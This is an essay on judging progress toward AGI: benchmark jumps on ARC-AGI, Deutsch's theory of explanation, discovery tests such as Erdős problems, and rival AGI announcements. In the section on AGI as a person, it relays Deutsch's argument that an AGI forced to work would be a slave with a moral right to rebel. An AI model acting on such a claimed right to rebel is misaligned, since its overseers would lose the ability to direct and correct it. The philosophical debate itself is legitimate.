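The jump on ARC-AGI-1 looks different beside the index. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* gives the best result for OpenAI's o1 models as 32%, and the ECI scores come from Epoch AI:

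| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5% | 128.8 |
| o1 (December 2024) | up to 32% | 142.7 |
| o3 | 75.7% | 147.1 |

From GPT-4o to o1, the index of general performance rose by 14 points and the puzzle score by at most 27. From o1 to o3, the index rose by only 4 points, but the puzzle score rose by at least 44. The comparison is rough because the ECI score is for the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, and OpenAI confirmed that ARC Prize had tested a different version.

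Part of the explanation may be that the puzzles were all about equally hard for the models. In a related index of maths tests, Epoch AI assumes that a model's chance of answering a question correctly follows an S-shaped curve as its ability increases. The chance hardly changes while the question is far too hard, rises steeply when the model's ability is close to the question's difficulty, and levels off once the question is easy. If a test's questions are similarly difficult, a model that improves steadily will fail nearly all of them for years and then soon pass most of them. An index that combines many tests of different difficulty rises more evenly, because the model's ability is usually close to the difficulty of at least one test.

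ARC-AGI-1 also gives no credit for a grid with even one wrong cell. Suppose a model gets each cell of a 100-cell grid right 97% of the time, independently of the others. It will get the whole grid right about 5% of the time. If it improves to 99.7% per cell, that rises to about 74%. These results are close to the scores of GPT-4o and o3 only by coincidence. Real mistakes in different cells aren't independent, because a solver who finds the rule usually gets every cell right and one who doesn't may get many wrong. Some of the jump might therefore remain if ARC Prize gave partial credit.

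### A small step in the index

The index isn't perfectly smooth either. o1 was one of the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well eight kinds of curve fit four measures of AI progress. On three of the measures, including the ECI, the best fit was two separate straight lines, one for earlier models and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep.

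In its September 2026 data, Epoch AI puts the rates at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. When the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for other models was at about 132.6. The step between them is less than 5 points, or about four months of progress at the reasoning models' rate. If the two lines are right, the step is real, but it is far smaller than you would expect from the jump from 5% to 75.7%.

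There are reasons to doubt that a single invention abruptly sped up progress. On any single measure, several smoothly accelerating curves fitted nearly as well as the pair of lines. Developers also changed several things within a few months, including how much computing power models used to answer and how much they trained by trial and error. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in its index to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. If that date is right, reasoning models can't explain all of the acceleration, though such a change is hard to date precisely from a few models.

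The acceleration may not have been general. The three measures that showed it relied heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers and developers have concentrated their training. The fourth measure, WeirdML, gives models only five attempts to submit working code, without other tools. It showed no acceleration, but Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

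### When a jump is evidence of a change in kind

A jump on one test is weak evidence of a new kind of intelligence until we have ruled out more ordinary explanations. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking whether the jump persists under different scoring rules, question subsets and prompts, and whether a mechanism explains it. By analogy with Suddendorf's point about extinct species, it also helps to test intermediate models. The ARC-AGI-1 score seems to leap by 70 points if we compare only GPT-4o and o3, but it rises in two large stages when we include o1.

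Another check is whether the old method could have produced the same result with more resources. Kowatek reports that earlier models could not have matched o3's results even with more computing power. If so, o3 differed from them in more than the amount of computing it used. However, more computing power also raised o3's own score. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, reports that the cheaper version of o3 scored 82.8% on 400 public puzzles and cost $6,677 to run, or about $17 per puzzle. The version with far more computing power scored 91.5%.

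The jump should also appear on other tests of the same ability, especially ones the developers didn't prepare for. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. This was fair, since Chollet had provided them for that purpose, but as with Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3, the result doesn't show how well the model would learn something unrelated.

By these standards, o3 probably did mark a change in kind in the way language models work on a problem, but not in their overall intelligence. Earlier models mostly answered straight away, while reasoning models could try one approach and switch to another if it was failing. This resembles the change from an agent that repeats what worked last time to one that plans ahead. Such a change can make a huge difference to a game or puzzle that requires it and very little difference to most other tasks.

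## Creating new explanations: Deutsch's argument and tests of discovery

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded quantum computation, holds an extreme version of the leap reading. He thinks people can create new explanations, that a system either has this ability or lacks it, and that no mind could differ in kind from one that has it. He also thinks a machine could not get closer to this ability by scoring better on set tasks. In 2026, however, AI systems began to solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, so there is now evidence to compare with his argument.

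### The four steps of the argument

Deutsch's argument starts from the claim that people create explanations, accounts of why something happens or what it is for. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he describes early humans learning by watching one another. Someone cuts a groove in a piece of wood, gathers dry kindling and puts it in the groove. To copy him usefully, a learner has to guess what each action is for. Most first guesses are wrong, so the learner also has to criticise them and come up with better ones. The idea that knowledge consists of guesses that people improve by criticism comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. Deutsch adds that weighing the evidence for existing guesses is not enough, because it never produces a new one.

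The second step is that this ability is universal, meaning that anyone who has it can in principle explain anything that can be explained. Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) has a chapter on jumps to universality. Writing is an example. A system with one picture for each word needs another picture for every new word, so adding pictures never brings it close to being an alphabet. An alphabet can write any word, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

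Third, Deutsch argues that getting better at set tasks doesn't bring a machine closer to this ability. Chess programs, he says, have improved since 1948 by confining their search ever more narrowly to moves likely to lead to checkmate. A general intelligence could also refuse to play, choose the most interesting move instead of the winning one, or invent a new game. A chess program can't consider these options, because its designers excluded them to make it good at chess. In his 2012 essay *Creative blocks*, Deutsch calls what distinguishes human brains "qualitatively different from all other functionalities" and says that programmers can't specify it the way they specify everything else. They could hardly list the correct outputs in advance, since an explanation is new only if nobody has it yet.

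The last step in Deutsch's argument is that human brains can think anything an AGI can. He holds that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a certain basic set of operations can do whatever any other computer can. An old phone with enough memory and time, for example, could run a supercomputer's program. He adds that technology could make up any difference in speed and memory between brains and AGIs. If he is right, the quality superintelligence that Bostrom describes is impossible.

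### Where each step can be doubted

The first step seems the safest, at least for people, though it is less clear that only people can do this. Deutsch says that no other living ape can imitate complicated new behaviour, an empirical claim that could turn out to be wrong.

The second step must account for differences between people. The interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast asked Deutsch whether everyone can explain everything that the cleverest people can. He mentioned a survey that put more than a fifth of Americans at the lowest level of literacy, where people may be unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence. It is hard to believe that all of them could invent quantum computing if they wanted to. Deutsch can reply that people differ in memory, speed, knowledge and interests, and that none of these is a limit in principle. But that makes his claim very hard to test, because any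 failure to understand something could be due to a lack of time or interest.

Deutsch's own history of the human mind has the same problem. He thinks that for hundreds of thousands of years our ancestors had the ability to create explanations but invented almost nothing, because their cultures suppressed new ideas. If so, a creature can have this ability and show hardly any sign of it, and a machine that had never discovered anything might have it too.

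Evolution is the best reason to doubt the third step. It selected our ancestors only for leaving descendants, yet it produced people who understand physics. Optimising for one thing has therefore produced explainers as a by-product at least once, and training a model to predict text might do the same. A reader in an online discussion of *Creative blocks* raises another objection, that creativity must be some form of search, which experience makes more efficient. On this view, better learning and better search are progress towards AGI. A critic in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* similarly rejects Deutsch's claim that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades.

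A weaker version of the third step still holds. People might invent an alphabet while trying to simplify their pictures, but they couldn't tell how close they were by counting the pictures. Similarly, training on set tasks could lead to AGI even if the scores didn't measure how far away it was.

The last step confuses carrying out a computation with understanding it. Someone with enough paper could carry out every step of a program by hand without understanding any of it. So the fact that brains can imitate any computation doesn't show that people could understand every thought a machine might have. Using a device to add memory and speed may not help, because if the device did most of the thinking, it would be hard to say that the person was the one who understood the result.

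### Altman's question about quantum gravity

On 24 September 2025, the publisher Mathias Döpfner asked Sam Altman on stage in Berlin about his favourite book, David Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*. Döpfner then surprised Altman by bringing Deutsch in by live link from Oxford, according to TelecomLive's *Would that be enough to convince you*. Altman asked Deutsch to suppose that a future model, GPT-8, worked out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would reconcile gravity with quantum physics. Altman also specified that the model could tell the story of its discovery, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it solves quantum gravity*.

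Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, as The Decoder reports in *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. The story had to include why the model chose that problem and how it solved it. He said we know that people are general intelligences from their stories, because human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations".

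Deutsch thereby conceded that a successor to today's language models could be an AGI and that people outside the machine could recognise it, though he did not agree that solving quantum gravity would be enough on its own. This wasn't quite a reversal, since he had already written in 2019 that we would know an AGI when we saw one.

The condition about the story is hard to check, because a language model can write a plausible account of why it chose a problem even if a researcher gave it the problem. The account would be stronger evidence if records from before the discovery showed which problems the model considered and which ones it gave up on.

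### An AGI as a person

Deutsch's argument also has moral implications for using AGI as a substitute for human labour. He considers an AGI a person if it creates explanations as people do and chooses its own aims. In his view, designing one that can't help playing chess would be as wrong as raising a child to be unable to choose their own path in life, and an AGI forced to work would be a slave with a moral right to rebel. He wants AGIs to have full "human" rights.

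On this view, machines that could do all human work would probably include some that nobody has the right to own. In Restrepo's model, for example, machines advance science while nearly all income goes to the computers' owners. If advancing science requires creating explanations, some of that income would belong to the machines.

The opposite view is that a system's ability to do work doesn't show whether it has interests. A being has interests only if things can go well or badly for it, and a program that writes a perfect legal brief may have no more at stake than a printer does. Passing an exam or a test of learning wouldn't settle the question, because these tests measure only what the system can do.

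Deutsch accepts much of this. He says that giving Siri humiliating tasks does it no harm, and that a program doesn't get closer to being a person by keeping a Turing test judge guessing for longer. The disagreement is about whether a system could create explanations without caring about anything. Deutsch assumes that it couldn't, because he considers choosing one's own aims part of thinking. He may be right about people, but it is at least easy to imagine a machine that has no aims of its own and finds new theories on request, and his moral objection would not apply to it.

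### Hassabis's 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of discovery that doesn't require the machine to tell its story. Zaruko's *The Einstein Test* (2026) reports that he described it in an interview in Bangalore in February 2026. Researchers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911, then see whether it could find general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying, "If that is possible, that would be AGI."

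The early cut-off date is meant to rule out memory. A current model can explain general relativity because it has read thousands of explanations, whereas a model trained only on text up to 1911 would have to produce the theory itself. We also know what a good answer looks like, because general relativity accounts for a discrepancy that astronomers had already found. Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts.

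The test would be hard to run properly:

- Much less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on, so the system might fail for lack of reading. Someone who defines intelligence as efficient learning might not accept this excuse, since Einstein had read far less.
- Later knowledge could leak in through a modern preface or a scan with the wrong date.
- The researchers know the answer. If the system proposed 10,000 theories and a physicist picked out the right one, the physicist would have done part of the work.
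- The request could give away the problem. Asking for a theory of gravity that fits special relativity tells the system what Einstein had to decide for himself.

The cut-off year also affects how hard the test is. By 1911 Einstein had published his idea that a falling person doesn't feel their own weight, and had predicted that gravity bends light. A system trained on these papers would already have much of the groundwork for general relativity. A cut-off of 1904 would be a much stricter test, since it would also exclude special relativity.

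Failing the test would prove little about general intelligence, because almost every human would fail it too. Passing would be much better evidence, though developers could easily tailor a system to a single famous discovery. Researchers could improve the test by using dozens of discoveries from different years and choosing them only after the system is finished.

### Erdős problems under fixed conditions

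Open problems avoid some of these difficulties, since nobody yet knows the answers, but it isn't always obvious which problems are open. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed hundreds of them. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had only found existing solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, had marked these ten as open because he didn't know of any solutions.

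Real solutions followed in 2026. One concerned how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could have many more such pairs than a grid. In May, OpenAI's *Model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* announced that an internal model had found an infinite family of arrangements with substantially more. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. OpenAI says the model was general-purpose, with no special training in mathematics and no software for searching through proof strategies.

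A company can announce its successes without saying how often it failed. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, therefore gave every model the same 68 problems. Bloom chose those that seemed most difficult and interesting from the 652 still open on his site in August 2026. A human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a leading journal. Each model got one attempt per problem, with up to $300 of computing, up to 72 hours and no internet access. It had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

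GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Claude Fable solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also reports less systematic attempts with larger budgets and different harnesses. Counting these, Astra solved five:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
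| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The three extra solutions each cost more than $300, so the spending limit explains part of the difference between two and five solutions. Spending more didn't help much on the other problems, where Astra failed in all 172 attempts. The whole effort cost over $220,000.

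The rules probably make the scores too low, because writing a proof in Lean can be far more work than finding it. A model could therefore make a major discovery and still score nothing. The proof about points one unit apart took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet written in Lean.

Other people and systems also solved some of the problems quickly once they tried them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or machines had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release. Bloom had estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before August.

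### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

That release came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by a model it had not released. They form 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, and that most results took about as much computing as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking. If each family answers one problem and the results are correct, the model solved about 9% of the problems.

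Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of release because a wrong sign in one invalidated an argument on which the other two depended. OpenAI revised 14 others. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks that some contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve.

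After Lean has checked a proof, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge examined OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and found that the Lean proof didn't correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen still thinks the Lean version solves the problem, but people who read only the paper would be studying a different proof from the one the computer had checked.

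Opinions of the October results vary widely. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who had proved the result related to the Riemann hypothesis would get "an instant Fields Medal", the best-known prize in mathematics (quoted in Hindustan Times, *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*). That result was an exception to OpenAI's usual three-hour procedure, and people had edited the paper to make it readable. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his field. Only seven seemed noteworthy to him, and only one had a Lean proof (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026).

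Many of the manuscripts are also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who found the solution to one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. For Deutsch this would be a serious failing, because a proof can establish that something is true without explaining why. But some famous human proofs were also nearly unreadable at first, and other people later turned them into explanations. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* reports that an independent advisory group of mathematicians called the release the beginning of human understanding of the results.

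It is also unclear how many of the ideas were new. When OpenAI announced ten results by Astra in August, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The results still have value, since human mathematicians also build on recent papers, but they are weaker evidence that the model had thought of something nobody else had. An earlier AI solution came close to what people ordinarily mean by a new idea. According to Quanta Magazine, it used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and related techniques solved other important problems within days.

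### Solving problems and posing them

In heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis says that AI would have to come up with groundbreaking conjectures as well as solve existing ones. He makes the same point about games in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, where he asks whether a system that plays Go at champion level could have invented the game.

Erdős or another mathematician thought of each of the 68 questions in FrontierMath Erdős, and Bloom decided that each was worth asking. The machines received a precise statement of each problem and a way to check the answer automatically. This is much like chess, where the goal is fixed and only the route to it is unknown, so Deutsch could accept all of Astra's solutions without changing his mind.

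The model may have posed some of the questions in the October manuscripts itself. Several mathematicians suggested this because the questions were very specific or went against what experts believed, and they doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model can already pose problems, though experts may not need the answers to questions they would never have asked.

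Choosing good questions is harder than producing them. A simple program could change one word in every known theorem to produce new statements to prove or disprove. Mathematicians have worked since 1742 on whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, while a similar question about numbers whose digits add up to 17 might be just as hard but interest nobody. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* notes that work on a difficult problem can lead to new techniques, connections between fields and further questions. A problem is good partly because it leads to such results, and people often find out only years later whether it does.

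Solving problems also overlaps with posing them. A long proof usually depends on smaller claims that nobody has stated before, and whoever writes the proof has to guess which would be useful and true. A model that solves a hard problem has therefore probably posed many small ones. But the published evidence doesn't show a model choosing a large problem for itself and changing what other researchers work on as a result.

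Goertzel's complaint that Astra lacks a creative spark is consistent with this gap, but it is weak evidence. He was describing his own use of the model to Musser, within two weeks of its release. He said it did nothing he couldn't do himself, but that presumably doesn't apply to Erdős problems. The October manuscripts also came from a model he hadn't used.

The difference between solving problems and posing them may matter less for mathematicians' jobs. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said OpenAI's release had wiped out the entire research programmes of some early-career mathematicians. Much of a young researcher's work is solving problems that a supervisor or other mathematicians have already chosen, and a machine can replace that work without choosing problems itself.

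To test directly how well machines pose questions, researchers could give mathematicians a mixture of new questions from people and machines, without saying which were which, and record which ones the mathematicians chose to work on. Quick ratings would favour questions that merely sound deep. Checking which questions had led to new results after five or ten years would be better, but the models tested would be long out of date by then.

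## Announcements that AGI has arrived

Hassabis and Deutsch said in advance what would convince them that a machine was an AGI. Most of the people who have announced AGI since 2023 instead started with an existing system, then either gave a definition that it met or gave none. Their dates for the arrival of AGI differ by several years, although they were looking at much the same series of language models.

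### Generality through language

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig gave the earliest date in their 2023 essay, which counted large language models as AGI. "We got AGI when we started to have language," Agüera y Arcas told Musser. He calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much wider range of abilities. Today's models can also use other software for tasks they do poorly, which widens the range further.

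In humans, language and reasoning can be separated. Brain damage can destroy a person's speech but leave them able to do maths, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models have no clean separation between the two, which seems fair, since his claim only has to be true of machines.

The weakness of his definition is that it sets almost no minimum level of ability. If the first barely articulate models were AGI, AGI arrived without replacing any workers, and Astra's launch was just an improvement to it. That is acceptable to someone who uses "AGI" for the step from narrow to general AI, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know when machines will be able to do most jobs.

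In early 2026 four researchers at the University of California, San Diego, declared in a comment in *Nature* that the problem of creating AGI had been solved. They required a machine to have a wide range of abilities at a reasonable level, which is roughly what we ask of people, but not to be perfect or have a humanlike mind. The claim was harder to dismiss than it would have been when models were barely articulate.

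In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that people who announce AGI confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. They also argue that statistical approximation isn't general intelligence. Their first argument is stronger, because researchers can check it by giving a model unfamiliar work outside any test. If the model proved as flexible as a person, it would be odd to deny its intelligence because it works by statistical approximation.

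### Jensen Huang's changing definitions

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used to train Astra. In 2023 he expected AI to do about as well as a typical person on "basic intelligence" tests within five years, according to Mint's *Nvidia’s Huang says human-level AI has arrived. Don’t get too excited*. In March 2026 he accepted a very different standard when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how soon an AI system would be able to start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion.

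Nvidia CEO Huang told Fridman, "I think it's now," and added, "I think we've achieved AGI." Jacobs (2026), in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*, reports that Huang was using a modest standard. He had in mind an agent whose app became an instant success and perhaps died away after a couple of months. "You said a billion," he told Fridman, "and you didn't say forever." He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

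Fridman's question sounds like a demanding version of the labour reading, since running a company is a difficult job. In Huang's version, luck could be enough to meet the test. If 100,000 agents each launched an app with a 1 in 50,000 chance of becoming a billion-dollar fad, we should expect about two successes, even if none of the agents knew how to run a company.

By August, Huang was calling AGI a senseless goal and stressing the need for more computing power, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter* quotes him as saying on an earnings call, "For many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI." But a pocket calculator also beats people at many tasks, if each kind of sum counts as one, so doing many tasks well isn't enough to make a system general.

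On 6 September, three days after Astra's launch, Huang wrote on X that AGI had arrived. He added that OpenAI had trained the model on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, after deleting a post that said 300,000. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that he didn't mention the billion-dollar company this time. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, who complained of "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang obviously did, and although that doesn't make him wrong, he gave readers no other basis for judging his claim.

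### What Greg Brockman claimed

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI at the press briefing for Astra on 3 September 2026, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026). He predicted that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to Astra.

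He left it "up to the reader to decide for themselves" whether AGI had arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). But he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", which Axios quoted in its headline, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman, who had already called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report that Siegler quotes.

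To say that AGI had arrived, Brockman needed a threshold that Astra had crossed and earlier models hadn't, and he didn't give one. OpenAI's charter also needs such a threshold for its promise to stop competing with a careful rival. A vague idea can still be a good mission, since a hospital can promote health without saying exactly when a patient becomes healthy.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports that Brockman considered Astra a possible start of the AGI era. The closest he came to giving a reason was the model's ability to use a computer. Engineers used to write a separate connector for each program they wanted a model to use, which Brockman said had held the field back. Astra can work through the screen instead, filling in forms and moving through spreadsheets, often faster than a person.

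A model's ability to use a screen gives some support to the claim that AGI has arrived. A model with connectors for fifty programs can act only in those fifty, but one that can use a screen can at least try any program, including one released yesterday. This matters for replacing office workers, and working out how to use unfamiliar software is also a modest kind of learning. But an accountant's job requires much more than operating accounting software.

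Brockman also told reporters that AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment he had originally predicted. If so, there may be no first AGI, and calling Astra the first means choosing which point in a gradual process to count as AGI's arrival. His account also gives little support to anyone who expects AGI to be a sudden step.

Reporters supplied the missing definition themselves. The Next Web used OpenAI's phrase about systems "generally smarter than humans", while TechRepublic used the charter's test of economically valuable work. Forlini's version was stricter than the charter's because it covered *all* such work. A reader of all three could think Brockman had made three different claims.

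Shortly before the briefing, Sam Altman had called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on the Sources podcast, Information Age reports. He said that declaring it would have no significance, but also that it was "sort of" here, or "close, at least". So he and Brockman agreed that the boundary was vague and that current models were somewhere near it. They disagreed mainly about whether this was worth announcing. Brockman repeated his claim in mid-September in an interview with the investment firm a16z, according to Sina's *OpenAI联合创始人布罗克曼：人类已迈入通用人工智能时代* (2026), a Chinese news report.

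### The missing GDPval score

If Brockman meant the charter's definition, OpenAI published the wrong evidence. The launch relied on the ARC-AGI-3 games, mathematics, cybersecurity and demonstrations of computer use, but included no score on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional work. TechRepublic notes that this is odd for a company whose charter defines AGI by economically valuable work.

The demonstrations included office work. In a video, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while it also searched for food and booked a tennis court. OpenAI said Astra could draft a tax return from a wage statement. People get paid for these tasks, but companies choose their own demonstrations, and Axios cautions that it is not yet clear how well Astra can do such work without critical errors.

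Among the benchmarks with published scores, AutomationBench is one of the closest to paid work. It tests whether agents can complete business processes that involve several programs. Astra scored 41.4%, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The article also reports that on Artificial Analysis's own version of GDPval, Astra ranked well below where its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been.

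OpenAI may have left GDPval out because earlier models had already scored so high that there was little room to improve, or because Astra's score was disappointing. The Artificial Analysis result makes the second explanation more likely, though that ranking includes no human professionals. Even a very high GDPval score wouldn't have proved that Astra met the charter's definition, but it would have been more relevant than a perfect cybersecurity score.

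If Brockman instead meant that Astra is generally smarter than people, the games and the mathematics are better evidence. But a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 can't be enough for AGI. According to TechRepublic, Nvidia got Claude Opus 5 from about 30% to 100% by adding elaborate memory and tools, and Brockman would presumably not conclude from this that Anthropic had built the first AGI.

Some of OpenAI's figures also changed around the launch. A draft for journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, and the live page gave 99.9%. Those numbers match ARC Prize's results for two reasoning settings, so OpenAI probably just switched to the better one. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, see the shifting figures as a sign of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test with small changes and looking for the highest score. The 1.3-point difference hardly matters, but OpenAI changed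 the reported rate at which Astra invents facts from 4.2% to 2.0% and back, which is more worrying because an employer would need to know that rate before leaving the model to work alone.

### The critics' standards

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, judged Astra by the full range of human mental abilities. He told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. In his view, ARC-AGI-3 measures only how well a system adapts to new problems, and there will probably never be a single test of AGI. He is very likely right that Astra fails at some things an eight-year-old can do, but withholding the label because of a single gap is a strict standard. The number and importance of the gaps should matter more than whether any exist.

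Rebecca Johnson, who studies the evaluation of AI at the University of Sydney, objects to both of OpenAI's definitions. She asks why economic value, the charter's standard, should define general intelligence. She also objects that "generally smarter than humans" leaves unclear which humans, at what, and with which tools. She concludes that a high score can't by itself show that a system belongs to "a fundamentally different category of intelligence". This is a good argument against treating Astra's scores as proof of a leap. She also says that Astra isn't AGI because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Strictly, though, without a stable definition we can't say whether Astra is AGI.

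Marcus has a more specific standard, a list of ten things that a system should be able to do, which he drew up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. Roytburg mentions three of them: writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, laughing at the right moments in a film, and mastering a new video game within hours. She presents the list as making the idea of a well-educated adult concrete, but very few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-worthy screenplay. Forrester, a consultancy, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts towards superintelligence, which seems fair for the screenplay. Mastering a video game is a much more ordinary requirement, and Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it could do so, at least for small games.

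In a comment that the forum user gleem quotes in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus said multiple reports suggested that Astra was "a genuine advance". He felt vindicated that it builds explicit models of a situation out of symbols, an approach he had urged AI researchers to take for nearly a decade. So a critic can believe that Astra works in an importantly new way and still deny that it is AGI.

Joscha Bach also judges intelligence by efficiency, but his standard is higher than Chollet's. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. No human meets that standard, and neither would a machine that learned every skill exactly as fast as people do. Astra did well on the games it played, but ARC Prize measured it only against human efficiency.

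The economist Basil Halperin, of the University of Virginia, suggests looking at real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about one point to real rates. If investors believed that AI was about to raise growth by eight points, real rates should rise by about eight points.

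Rates have risen three to four points since 2021, according to Roytburg, but not to the roughly 10% that the AI companies' boldest growth forecasts would imply. Halperin trusts rates more than share prices because higher rates make future profits worth less today, so real AGI could push Nvidia's shares down. They fell 2% on the first trading day after Huang's post. His test measures what investors expect AI to do to the economy, and they could be wrong. It can't show whether Astra is intelligent, but it is a useful check on anyone who says AGI has arrived and means by this that growth is about to explode.

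### One claim, several verdicts

The preprint by Aguilera Briones shows more precisely how the choice of definition decides the outcome. The claim he tests is that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He put this claim together from arguments common between 2023 and 2025, so it isn't a quotation from anyone. The verdicts are one author's scoring, and no independent researcher has repeated it:

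| Kind of definition | What it requires | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Better results than people on chosen tasks | Yes, if the tasks are broad enough |
| Economic | Replacing human workers | Undecided without evidence from the labour market |
| Levels of AGI | At least "competent" across most tasks | No, only "emerging" |
| Human mental abilities | Matching an educated adult on every ability | No, because of gaps such as long-term memory |
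| Efficient learning | Learning new things as efficiently as people | No, because of low scores on ARC-AGI-2 |
| No threshold | Nothing | Refuses to answer |

The claim gets much of its appeal from the phrase "well-educated adult", which seems to come from Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI. They require a machine to match such an adult on all ten of their abilities, while the claim requires only that it do better on many tasks. A machine that beat most graduates in law, history and chemistry exams but forgot every conversation by the next morning would satisfy the claim but not the definition.

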